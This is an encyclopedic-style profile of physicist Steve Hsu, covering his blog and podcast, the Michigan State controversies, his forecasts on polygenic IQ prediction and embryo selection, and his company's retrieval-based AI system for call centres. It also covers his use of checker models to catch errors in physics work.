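# Steve Hsu's Information Processing and Manifold: his views on AI, genomics and China, and how his forecasts have held up

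## The blog, the podcast and their author

Steve Hsu (born 1966) is an American theoretical physicist, a professor at Michigan State University and a founder of several technology companies. He has written the blog *Information Processing* since 2004 and hosted the podcast *Manifold* since 2019. He writes about almost anything, including mixed martial arts, but for two decades he has kept returning to human intelligence and its genes, machine intelligence, and the rise of China. He has made fairly definite forecasts about all three, and has founded companies that depend on his being at least partly right about the first two.

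### Career

Hsu grew up in Ames, Iowa, graduated from Caltech at 19 and finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1991. After a junior fellowship at Harvard, he taught at Yale and then, from 1998, at the University of Oregon. His physics research is mostly about the early universe, black holes and quantum theory. He never gave it up, and in April 2024 he posted a new paper, written with Xavier Calmet, on how the radiation from an evaporating black hole could carry information about its interior (Hsu, 2024).

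Hsu also started companies during his academic career. In 2000 he took leave from Oregon to start SafeWeb, which let people browse the web anonymously. The security firm Symantec bought it in 2003. He later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos from in vitro fertilization, and Othram, which analyses DNA for criminal investigations. In 2023 he helped to found SuperFocus, which builds AI assistants for businesses. He also advised BGI, a genomics institute in Shenzhen, China, on a search for the genetic basis of intelligence.

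Michigan State made him vice president for research and graduate studies in 2012. The choice looked odd on paper, because his only administrative job had been running an Oregon physics institute with a budget just under $74,000 (Miller, 2012, *New Director's Experience a Plus for MSU*), while Michigan State spent more than $400 million a year on research. Lou Anna Simon, then the university's president, wanted an entrepreneur at a time of "shrinking federal research dollars", as she put it in MSUToday's *Stephen Hsu named new MSU research vice president*.

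### Information Processing

The earliest posts are short and mostly about markets. On 28 November Hsu (2004) posted a BusinessWeek graph of American inflation, noted that goods had been getting cheaper for four years while services kept getting more expensive, and asked when outsourcing would start to hold down the price of services. The post contains nothing else, and for much of the blog's life he wrote posts like it or excerpted someone else's article with a line or two of comment. One post from December 2010 just lists podcasts he had enjoyed, and after an interview about the financial crisis Hsu (2010) added only that he thought he agreed with all of it.

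A few posts from different years show the blog's range. In June 2005, Hsu (2005) reported that a Canadian program had matched the average person on the verbal analogies of the SAT, the American college entrance test, by extracting relations between words from a terabyte of text. He thought it impressive but "far short of passing the Turing test". In *Please spit*, posted on 30 June 2011, Hsu (2011) said he had just signed an order for $50,000 worth of saliva kits for collecting DNA. Two years later, Hsu (2013) recommended introductions to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours the explanation with the shortest computer program. He saw it as a formal version of the physicist's hunch that simple laws underlie a complicated universe, but warned that in practice "the devil is in the details".

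Hsu's tags show roughly how often he blogged about each subject. The sidebar of his Blogspot site, where Hsu (2020) also answered his critics at Michigan State, lists 420 posts on physics, 325 on genetics, 275 on finance, 249 on China, 206 on AI and 190 on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. A post can have several tags, so the numbers overlap.

Hsu's regular posting on Blogspot had slowed by 2020. Reletter, a newsletter database, lists 3,366 posts for the blog after its move to Substack, including the old archive, an average of about 170 a year. The archive has 107 for 2020. From January to 12 May 2024 Hsu published only 18, and 15 of those announced a recorded conversation or lecture. In the last one, he said he would write only on Substack from then on because Google had gradually stopped supporting Blogspot. Some of his Substack articles, including one on Iranian missiles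 and Israeli defences, began as long posts on X.

It is hard to say how many people read Hsu. On one day in June 2005, ten searches for the film *Primer* made up a quarter of the blog's search traffic, so about 40 readers arrived through search that day. Reletter shows its current subscriber figure only to paying customers. There is better evidence of who reads him. In a June 2020 appeal carried by the SSC Podcast (2020), Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex credited Hsu with helping him and "thousands of other people" to understand genetics and neuroscience. Alexander was defending a friend, and "thousands" is his impression.

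### Manifold

Michigan State's research office, which Hsu then ran, launched the podcast in January 2019 with Corey Washington, the office's director of analytics, as co-host, according to Podcast Business Journal (2019). The name Manifold is a pun, and Hsu (2019) gave both meanings in *On with the Show*: the everyday "many and various" and the mathematical term for a space that looks flat close up. By 2022 he was hosting alone with new episode numbering, and he re-released a 2020 conversation with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, from what he now called the original podcast, as number 13.

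Hsu's *Manifold* had reached 162 episodes by May 2026. A new one comes out every two weeks and usually runs for a little over an hour. Most are interviews, though Hsu sometimes records alone. Many interviews start with the guest's upbringing and career. Guests have included hedge fund investors, a solar fuel entrepreneur and the former CIA analyst Ray McGovern, who discussed the Kennedy assassination and the war in Ukraine.

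Much of the recent material is about AI, and three terms come up constantly. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters, trained to predict the next piece of text. The training program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction with the words that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the right answer would have scored a little higher. After enough repetitions, the model can answer questions, write code and reason in words. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In the solo episode *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, Hsu instead introduced the subject through geometry, explaining that concepts can be treated as points in an abstract space with many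 dimensions and that human thought may need only a few thousand basic dimensions.

Between 28 August 2025 and 21 May 2026 Hsu released 20 episodes, and AI was a main subject of half of them. Some were about what the models can do, such as an October 2025 interview with Lin Yang of UCLA on AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. In others, Hsu interviewed people who worry about where the technology is going. Richard Ngo, who forecast AI's capabilities and risks on OpenAI's governance team before he resigned, talked with Hsu for almost two hours in April 2026. Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, a research group that tries to infer what happens inside a neural network from the mathematical shape of its training problem. In the episode *AI DOOM*, he and Hsu talked for over an hour and a half about subjects from research funding to the case for pausing AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a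 co-founder of two institutes that study threats to human survival, was a guest in May 2026 and had discussed the same fears with Hsu in the first series, during the coronavirus pandemic.

Several of these interviews double as footage for *Machine God*, a feature-length documentary Hsu is making with John Greer, a writer and former startup founder, and Lei Huang, an AI researcher and ethnographer. Its working title was *Dreamers and Doomers*, after the people who want to build AI as fast as possible and those who think it may kill everyone. Hsu (2026), in *State of AI, Summer 2026*, said that the team changed the title partly because people in Berkeley found "doomer" insulting, though he gave the complaint little weight because he hears them say "doom" all the time. His model is Joan Didion's essay on San Francisco's hippies in the 1960s, and he wants to capture the Bay Area at what might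 be the last moment before AGI. He also wants the film to teach, because in his view powerful people worry about data centres and their children's jobs but hardly know of recursive self-improvement (AI models designing better successors, which do the same in turn) or the gradual handing over of important decisions to machines.

By August 2026 the team had finished filming and sent a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW festivals, according to Manifund's *Machine God documentary film* page, where the makers ask for donations. The page names 15 interviewees, most of whom work on the dangers of AI: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Tallinn, Ngo and Hoogland. Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a house for AI developers, is nearly the only enthusiast. The list may reflect who donates on Manifund, which is popular with AI safety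 donors. On the podcast Hsu also mentioned filming Beff Jezos, the best-known accelerationist, but viewers of the finished film will probably still hear more from people worried about AI.

### Slant and interests

Hsu puts great weight on measured mental ability. "Brainpower" is one of his most common tags, with 280 posts. In March 2017 he listened to the physicist Lawrence Krauss spend more than 20 minutes trying to explain a basic idea of particle physics to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and found it painful. In *The brute tyranny of g-loading*, Hsu (2017) took this as a lesson in how hard some ideas are. The "g" in the title is general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A task is g-loaded if it draws heavily on that factor.

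He also admires Chinese engineering. In the summer 2026 episode he explained a design change that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had made to its model, and called the people behind it "rather brilliant". He also had a practical reason for choosing DeepSeek, since it publishes its methods and the leading American laboratories do not. Still, *Manifold*'s coverage of China includes a good deal of praise. A March 2026 episode was titled "Shenzhen is the Technology Capital of the World".

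Hsu sympathizes with the people building AI, however much time he spends with the pessimists. In his Christmas post of 2023, when he was selling SuperFocus's AI assistants to call-centre companies in Manila, he predicted that such assistants would sharply cut the number of people who work in customer service. He told readers not to fear, because machine intelligence was "the beginning of a great adventure".

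That kind of overlap comes up often. In every set of show notes, Hsu lists his companies and his work as an adviser to venture capital and other investment firms, which matters when he discusses what AI companies are worth. The July 2026 episode opens with a recruiting message for Mechanize, a startup that builds practice environments for training and testing AI models. Hsu's notes give salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for technical jobs and promise a very good chance of an interview to anyone who applies through a link with his name in it. He described the people at Mechanize as friends and did not mention payment. The same message accompanies the Hoogland interview and *Machine God*, the episode in which Hsu discussed the film with Greer and Huang. In July he went on to argue that specially prepared training material explains most of the recent progress in AI for mathematics and physics.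 He may well be right, but his friends at Mechanize are in a closely related business.

### The disputes at Michigan State

Hsu's writing on genes and intelligence got him into trouble twice at Michigan State, where he was a vice president for eight years. In the autumn of 2012, Daniel HoSang, a political scientist at Oregon, warned a few faculty members by email that their new vice president was interested in projects with "strong Eugenicist overtones" (eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born). HoSang also objected to Hsu's blog. Discover's *A dangerous man* recounts that about five years earlier Hsu had called race "clearly" a valid biological concept on the blog and had treated it as an open question whether groups differ in more than superficial ways. In *My "controversial views"*, Hsu (2012) answered that genomics took up about 10% of his research effort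 and that journalists found it more titillating than black holes.

The second dispute began on 10 June 2020, in the weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, when the university's Graduate Employees Union posted a Twitter thread calling Hsu "a vocal scientific racist and eugenicist". The union wanted him removed as vice president but not as a professor, as Biopolitical Times reported in *#FireStephenHsu*. It cited old blog posts, a 2017 interview with Stefan Molyneux, whom it described as a white supremacist, and money from Hsu's office for the psychologist Joe Cesario, whose studies had found officers no more likely to shoot Black citizens than white ones. It also alleged that Hsu had broken conflict-of-interest rules over Genomic Prediction. In *With Friends Like These*, the union's president, Bird (2020), wrote that population geneticists had signed its letter to say that a physicist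 was misrepresenting their field. The student association also called for Hsu's removal. Samuel Stanley, by then the university's president, apologized for the Molyneux interview, and The State News (2020) quoted him calling the remarks "insensitive and divisive".

Hsu replied on 12 June that the charges were false and that he did "not endorse claims of genetic group differences". He pointed out that most of the contested posts discuss papers by other scientists. He went through several of the posts one by one, so Bird's complaint that he had only asserted his innocence is too harsh, but he did not address the conflict-of-interest charge. On race, Hsu did not claim that groups differ genetically in average intelligence, but he refused to rule it out in advance. In a 2018 post that Hsu (2020) later cited through the Wall Street Journal, he had argued that human dignity does not depend on the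 answer. His critics thought that a man with power over research funding did harm merely by treating the question as open.

More than 1,700 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a petition supporting him within days. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *Justice has no faction* that he had signed "after reflection". Stanley still announced on 19 June that Hsu would return to the faculty on 1 July. According to MSUToday's *Statement on resignation of Stephen Hsu* (2020), Stanley's reason was that people hear a senior administrator as speaking for the whole university. Hsu (2020) wrote that he had agreed to resign because he served at the president's pleasure, and he blamed a "twitter mob". He later complained that the university had never investigated whether the accusations were true. He kept his tenured post, and Genomic Prediction continued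 to sell its embryo tests.

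## Predicting and raising human intelligence from DNA

Hsu's genetic forecasts start from the idea that people differ at millions of places in their DNA, and that thousands of those differences probably each raise or lower intelligence slightly. With DNA and test scores from enough people, a computer could estimate each effect and add them up. A formula that estimates a trait from many DNA variants in this way is called a polygenic predictor. Parents could use it to choose among embryos, and scientists might one day edit the variants themselves.

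Hsu made the case to other scientists in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He then wrote a popular version, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, which the science magazine Nautilus published on 2 October 2014. At the time he was also helping BGI in Shenzhen look for the variants. BGI had DNA from more than 2,000 very bright people. About half were volunteers with strong academic credentials or exceptional test scores, and the rest came from programmes for gifted children, where they had scored at the one-in-10,000 level before they were 13.

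### One hundred standard deviations

Hsu's most famous claim is that an ideal combination of existing genetic variants would give a person an IQ of more than 1,000. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, all by the same amount. Each has a good and a bad version, and everyone has an independent 50% chance of getting the good one. The average person gets 5,000 good versions, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. Someone with 5,050 good versions is one standard deviation above average, with an IQ of 115. Someone with all 10,000 is 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations above average, or 1,500 IQ points. Hsu wrote only of "more than 1,000" points and doubted that IQ scores mean anything in this range.

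The figure of 100 standard deviations is based on the assumption that the good and bad versions of each variant are equally common. But from data on a few thousand people, Hsu estimated that the relevant variants mostly lower intelligence and are fairly rare, with frequencies of about 10% to 20%. If each of the 10,000 bad versions has a frequency of 10%, the average person carries 1,000 of them, the standard deviation is 30, and a person with none is 33 standard deviations above average. Hsu wrote that he had left frequency out for simplicity, but doing so tripled the result. Even 33 is far more than the six or so he attributed to John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his standard of genius.

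The calculation also assumes that the effects add up. Decent evidence supports this within the normal range. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, while those of siblings raised apart, who share half as much of their varying DNA, correlate at 0.38. Breeders of cattle and maize rely on the same assumption. In one maize experiment, after more than 100 generations of selection, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed in oil content by 32 times the original standard deviation. But part of that gap comes from breeding the low-oil strain downwards, and results from maize may not apply to human intelligence. Nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in a person with thousands of changes at once.

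A blogger attacked the whole idea in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), arguing that no one really knows what an IQ of 100 means, let alone 1,000. The claim about 100 is too strong, since IQ scores are stable and predict university results moderately well, but the point about 1,000 is fair, and Hsu had more or less conceded it.

Variants that raise intelligence might also do harm elsewhere in the body, because one variant can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In *The Future of Intelligence*, an October 2023 interview with The Latecomer, Hsu called this the most overblown concern among specialists, because there are so many variants that one trait can improve without harming another. That is plausible for a gain of a few points, but much less so for 100 standard deviations. Broiler chickens, one of his own examples, have more than quadrupled in size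 since 1957, and many now have bad legs and weak hearts.

Hsu was more cautious about editing. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so a predictor works even if it uses a neighbour of the variant that affects the trait, but editing requires finding the variant itself. Hsu told The Latecomer that "prediction only requires correlation", and he expected finding the causal variants to take a long time. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many variants at once may be "quite a few years away".

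### The million-genome forecast

Prediction was the nearer goal, and Hsu made a testable forecast about it. In *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (Nautilus, 31 August 2015), he expected "a sudden increase" in the effectiveness of his methods at about one million genomes, which he thought researchers would have within about a decade.

The number comes from compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing. A DNA chip reads several hundred thousand variants per person, and researchers often have data on fewer people than that. Ordinarily they could not solve for the effect of every variant, but with compressed sensing they can if most variants have no effect on the trait.

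The usual tool is the lasso. It gives each variant a weight, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A variant that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero, because any other weight would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. Researchers then relax the penalty in steps, which lets more variants in, and stop when the formula works best on people whose data wasn't used to fit it.

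Hsu and his collaborators worked out how many people this takes. Vattikuti, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Applying compressed sensing to genome-wide association studies*, simulated traits using real DNA data from 12,464 people, so they knew the right answers in advance. For a trait with half its variation due to genes, they needed about 30 people for every variant with an effect. The total number of variants on the chip hardly mattered. A trait with 10,000 relevant variants would therefore need 300,000 people. For intelligence, Hsu used a more cautious 100 people per variant, which gives a million.

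By this rule, the BGI collection was far too small. People with extreme scores are more informative than average people, but not enough for 2,000 of them to substitute for a million people.

"Sudden" was also stronger than the evidence supported. Vattikuti and colleagues found a sharp jump in accuracy only when genes completely determine a trait. With realistic amounts of noise, accuracy improves more gradually.

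In 2014, Hsu expected researchers to have enough data within five years to predict height from DNA, and perhaps within ten to predict intelligence. He wrote that an intelligence predictor that captured 60% or 70% of the variation would typically be off by about 8 IQ points.

### How well the predictors work

Predicting height from DNA worked well. In July 2017 the UK Biobank, a research collection of DNA and health data from about 500,000 British volunteers, released the data Hsu needed. In *Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height* (2017), Lello, Avery and colleagues, including Hsu, trained a lasso regression model on about 453,000 of the volunteers and tested it on 5,000 others. The model used about 20,000 genetic variants. Predicted and actual height correlated at 0.64, so the model explained about 40% of the variation in height (the square of the correlation).

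Most people's heights were within about 3 cm of the prediction. That share can't be much more than half, because with a correlation of 0.64 the spread of the errors is still 77% of the spread in height itself. In an American sample the correlation fell to 0.54, partly because the researchers had to use a more limited set of variants. Still, the result was a success, achieved three years after the forecast and with half of the forecast's million people.

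*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* used data from 5.4 million people to build a predictor that explains 40% to 45% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. That is about twelve times as much data as Lello and colleagues used, but it added very little accuracy, which fits their claim that they had already found most of what can be predicted from common variants. In other ancestries, the predictor explains only 10% to 24%. *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression* reports that twin and sibling studies attribute 70% to 80% of the variation to genes, well above even the European figure.

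Prediction has been much less accurate for intelligence. Lello and colleagues used years of education as a stand-in and explained only 9% of its variation, though accuracy was still rising as they added data. They were optimistic that more and better data would make predictions of cognitive ability as successful as those of height. According to Genes to Genomes' *From sequence to centimeters*, Hsu thought in 2018 that accurate prediction might work for most traits "in as little as five years".

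One of the largest studies of adult intelligence covered about 270,000 people. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* reports that the score built from it predicts about 5% of the variation in intelligence. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* reports that better scores predict 11% of the variation in cognitive ability and 14% in years of education among unrelated people. Geneticists' samples for education passed a million people in 2018, but predictive accuracy did not jump suddenly.

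Hsu has a reasonable excuse, because nobody has yet put together a million genomes with good IQ scores, but he had also forecast that this data would arrive. The UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and years of education are a poor substitute for a proper test.

Polygenic scores are also less accurate for choosing between embryos, because the embryos are siblings. Most studies compare unrelated people, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains. Parents who carry variants linked to education may also have more money and more books, so a score can pick up the effects of the home as well as of the child's own DNA. This added accuracy disappears when comparing siblings, and estimates of the loss range from about an eighth to about half.

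The best figure for siblings now comes from Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells the test. In September 2026 it presented a model that explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families, based on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That is a big improvement on 5%, but the typical error is still about 13 or 14 IQ points. Hsu had hoped for 8, and guessing that everyone has an IQ of 100 gives an error of 15.

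### Choosing an embryo

A weak predictor can still be useful to parents who already have several embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF). In embryo selection, genetic tests are used to choose which one to implant. Five to seven days after fertilization, the clinic takes a few cells from the embryo's outer layer, as *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains. A laboratory then reads the cells' DNA and calculates the scores.

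With ten embryos and a predictor that correlates at 0.3 with IQ, choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ gives an expected gain of about 5 points over choosing at random. Across the population, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people because they have the same parents, so the standard deviation among the embryos is 4.5 / √2, or about 3.2 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.2, or about 5 points.

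This assumes that the predictor works as well between siblings as between strangers, and that all ten embryos could become healthy babies. Many couples have far fewer to choose from. Going from ten embryos to a hundred would only raise the 1.54 to about 2.5.

Hsu had promised much more in 2014, when he wrote that parents with ten embryos could gain "15 or more IQ points", perhaps the difference between a child who struggles in school and one who finishes a good college degree. By the same formula, this was too high even on his own assumptions. A predictor that explains 60% to 70% of the variation in IQ gives a gain of about 13 points. Perfect knowledge of the genes gives 14.6 points if genes account for 80% of the variation, the top of his range.

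The companies' estimates are lower still. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, but only 7.2 between the highest and the average. The second figure is the one that matters to parents, and it matches what the formula gives for a predictor that explains 19% of the variance. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 points in mid-2025. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* cites an August 2025 Wall Street Journal story that put the gain from current models at only 3 or 4 points, with prices of up to $50,000.

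Hsu's own company, Genomic Prediction, has been more conservative. It sells LifeView, a test for abnormal chromosomes, directly to patients and through clinics, according to the complaint in *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction Inc. et al*. It also scores embryos for disease risk, but not for IQ. However, customers can forward the raw data to Nucleus under a partnership described in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, and Nucleus predicts IQ, height and handedness. Hsu had previously said that society should discuss selection for higher IQ before allowing it, but the partnership went ahead without much discussion.

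CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus now screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and for traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. So Hsu was right that such screening would become a product within about a decade.

It is less clear whether embryo selection for IQ is a good product. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that the average gain would be about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any particular child. Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that the scores are less accurate between siblings and across ancestries, and that selecting for one trait might also select for others that parents don't want. Better predictors have since raised the expected gain to 7 points, but the result for any one child is still uncertain, because 7 points is an average and the standard deviation of IQ among siblings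 is more than 10. Many parents who pay for the top-ranked embryo will get a child with a lower IQ than another of their embryos would have had.

In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Radar Digital reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine found in December 2025 that there was too little evidence to offer any polygenic screening as a clinical service, and that the society considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

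Hsu's reply concerns disease more than IQ. He compares the tests to home insurance. He told The Latecomer that for a thousand dollars, parents could avoid the worst risks and expect more healthy years for their child, and he complained that many bioethicists don't understand this. His argument is good if the tests reduce risk enough, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that discarding only the riskiest embryos achieves little, while choosing the lowest-risk embryo can help considerably. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, were more pessimistic about the same work and saw few benefits.

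Other critics would object even if the predictions were perfect. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies like Herasight pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

Hsu takes inequality seriously, whatever his opponents at Michigan State thought of his views on genetics. He told The Latecomer that he feared "a breakaway elite", with most of humanity unable to catch up however hard they studied. He wants governments to pay for the technology, and in 2014 he predicted that many eventually would. A gain of 7 points will not create a separate elite, but if the predictors keep improving, both his fear and his critics' fears will look more reasonable.

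### Smarter people or smarter machines

In his 2015 essay for Nautilus, Hsu asked whether AI or genetic modification would have the greater impact by 2050, and answered "yes", meaning both. He expected the two to work together, with smarter people building smarter machines.

Hsu doubted that machines would quickly match or surpass human intelligence on their own. Experts in a recent poll had expected human-level AI by about 2050 and superhuman AI less than 30 years later, but he thought they were probably overconfident. He argued that people underestimate how hard intelligence is to make because they see it all around them. He compared them to islanders who find aluminium propellers left over from the Second World War and think they could make them.

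He described AI as a search through an effectively infinite number of possible programs, very few of which behave intelligently. He said evolution had done this search by brute force, with trillions of creatures over billions of years, while engineers had fast computers but little idea where to look.

Hsu expected that by 2050 people would probably have begun editing embryos to produce people more intelligent than any in history. He thought they could help advance AI. Computing had depended on a few geniuses such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and even very bright people already found neural networks hard to understand. He found it hard to imagine systematic progress without deeper understanding, which he expected enhanced people to supply. They would invent better learning methods, which would reveal more about DNA and lead to still smarter people. He also thought that ethics would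 slow work on machines once they reached human level, because engineers can't casually reboot a being with memories and a sense of free will. He expected enhanced humans to drive change for the next hundred years, though machines might eventually surpass them.

As of December 2026, AI has advanced much faster than efforts to raise human intelligence through genetics. LLMs do original mathematics and carry out long programming jobs on their own. The oldest children chosen through Nucleus's embryo service, which opened in June 2025, are still babies, and nobody has announced a child edited for intelligence.

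Hsu was right that neural networks would remain mysterious, but wrong to think that this would hold them back so much. Engineers did not need to understand the program they were looking for, because training found it and scaling improved the results fairly reliably. They did not need enhanced humans either. Most of the help has gone from machine learning to genetics.

He had partly changed his mind by October 2023, when he agreed with The Latecomer's interviewer that AI "may outstrip progress in genomics". He still thought AI could take up to a hundred years to take over almost all of science, but he has since shortened that estimate considerably.

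## Making language models reliable: SuperFocus and the GPT-5 physics paper

In 2023 Hsu was also working on getting AI to quote the right price for a plane ticket. LLMs hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. Hsu has tried two remedies. His company SuperFocus makes a model answer from a customer's documents, and in his physics research he uses one model to check another's work.

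### Why language models make things up

In Grammens's *Steve Hsu*, a 2023 podcast interview, Hsu blames the training. The models learn to predict the next word, mostly in text from the internet, so they produce plausible language that fits the usual patterns. If a traveller asks the price of a ticket from Minneapolis to New York, $289 is a plausible answer whether or not any airline charges it. Plausible answers are often true, which is why LLMs are useful at all, but the basic model has no separate step for looking up the fare.

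Hsu says he raised this with OpenAI founders he has known for years, and they told him to wait for GPT-4. When it came out in March 2023, its accuracy on hallucination tests was somewhere above 80% by his reading, but he thought businesses needed 99%. He predicted that better models alone would almost certainly not solve the problem, and that has held up fairly well. Models have become much more accurate, but in July 2026 Hsu still warned physicists to check the models' output very carefully. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which is close to what he recommended.

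### How SuperFocus works

SuperFocus uses the LLM for its command of language and keeps the facts in a separate "memory" made from the customer's documents. Hsu gives the example of a phone company's call centre, where a caller wants to know whether her plan works in Italy and what it will cost.

A small model first identifies her question, however she phrases it. Software then fetches the relevant facts from the company's documents and puts them in a prompt with the question, so the main model has the answer before it starts writing. The main model turns this into a reply, for example that her plan includes unlimited data in Italy. Another model checks that the reply answers the question and contains nothing unsuitable. If the documents don't cover Italy, the system tells her so and suggests that she rephrase. Hsu counted this as a strength, since the chatbots of 2023 nearly always gave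 an answer anyway.

Hsu thought call centres suited the method because their subject matter is limited. Customers probably ask no more than about 1,000 different questions about a given phone, and staff could write good answers to them in a few days. A keyword search often fails when a caller uses the wrong words, but an LLM can match 50 versions of a question to the same answer. He expected such a system to beat the average trained employee, which is plausible for questions about roaming charges but less so for billing disputes.

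Most engineers would call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique named in 2020. A basic RAG system cuts documents into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. SuperFocus adds the extra models before and after, and its engineers adapt the system to each customer. Hsu told Grammens that the company had filed for patents, though he doubted they would matter much. He thought the engineering was the real barrier to competitors, including dealing with the delays in such a complicated system.

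RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate mistakes. The search may return last year's roaming charges, and a checker given the same outdated page will approve the wrong price. The main model can also misread a table.

Fine-tuning, which people often confuse with RAG, means training a model further on specialized text. Hsu said SuperFocus might fine-tune a model to make it better at talking about phones, but that this would not stop hallucination. The model would still generate a likely-sounding price from its parameters. The phone company would also have to retrain it whenever a price changed, whereas with RAG someone only has to edit a page.

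### The evidence for SuperFocus

The company's most impressive number comes from its founders. DBusiness' *SuperFocus*, a short company profile, reports that they connected an LLM to a memory and got 100% accuracy on questions from college textbooks. The profile doesn't name the textbooks, give the number of questions or say who marked the answers, and DBusiness warns that it doesn't verify what companies tell it. The test may also have been easy, because if the textbook was in the memory, the system mainly had to find the right page.

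By April 2025 Hsu was talking about replacing people with AI. The notes to Azhar (2025), *The difference between early and late AI adopters*, list a segment on how AI agents can replace 80–90% of call-centre calls, but cite no measurement. The figure depends heavily on what counts as replacing a call, because an AI can finish a conversation without solving the caller's problem.

Hsu had better evidence for a smaller effect. In 2023 he cited a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers in which an AI assistant made them roughly 15% more efficient. He guessed that SuperFocus could make workers 30% more efficient, and said that a call centre would then need a third fewer people. (If each worker handles 30% more calls, the centre needs 23% fewer people.) The study measured AI helping employees, so it doesn't support the claim that AI can handle nearly all the calls alone.

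Named customers are hard to find. Hsu said in 2023 that the company was running pilots and talking to some very large call-centre firms. He used Verizon as an example of a phone company but made clear that it wasn't a client. One investor was a fund in the Philippines, where by his account call centres produce 8% of national income. In its biography of Tushar Sheth, the co-founder and chief executive, the Embedded Vision Summit conference calls SuperFocus a seed-stage company, which usually means it is still at its first serious round of investment. In May 2026 G2's software listing, *SuperFocus Reviews*, carried the company's description of its product but no customer reviews. Hsu still listed SuperFocus among his companies in July. It may have satisfied customers who prefer to stay private, but outsiders have little reason to believe either the 100% or the 80–90% figure.

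SuperFocus's founding date is uncertain. DBusiness gives 2020, as does Robinson (2023), in *Save $10-20K in Bookkeeping Fees With Puzzle*, a bookkeeping company's blog post. But Hsu told Grammens in 2023 that Sheth had come to him almost a year earlier, and that they started before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His account suggests a founding date in the autumn of 2022, slightly before 2023, when the pilots were running. The 2020 date may refer to an earlier company of Sheth's, though that is a guess.

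### Using one model to check another

For his physics research, where he had no product manual to consult, Hsu used the generator–verifier method. One run of a model proposes a step, a separate run or another model looks for mistakes, and the generator revises before the cycle repeats. In the *Manifold* episode *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, released on 18 December 2025, Hsu showed how simple the checking can be. He told the second model that it was a world-class theoretical physicist and asked it to review each equation and each step of reasoning. Lin Yang's team at UCLA used much longer prompts in a similar system and got gold-medal results on Mathematical Olympiad problems from ordinary commercial models.

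Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its steps and the checker misses 20% of those mistakes. Undetected mistakes then remain in 2% of steps. A second checker would reduce this to 0.4%, but only if it tends to miss different mistakes, and it would add almost nothing if it missed the same ones.

Hsu often tests new models on his old papers, because he can easily tell whether they have understood them. In 2025 he tried GPT-5 on a 2014 paper about nonlinear quantum mechanics he had written with C. M. Ho. He asked it to compare two approaches, and mentioned that any nonlinear effect must involve the quantum state of the entire field. GPT-5 suggested the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, a little-used way of writing quantum field theory, and produced the equations at the core of his new paper. Hsu wrote in his companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that the main idea came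 "de novo" from GPT-5. He then used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max to calculate, find errors and draft the text.

Some suggestions were much worse. Hsu once had to learn a good deal of axiomatic quantum field theory, a mathematically rigorous branch outside his field, to find out that an idea was almost completely wrong.

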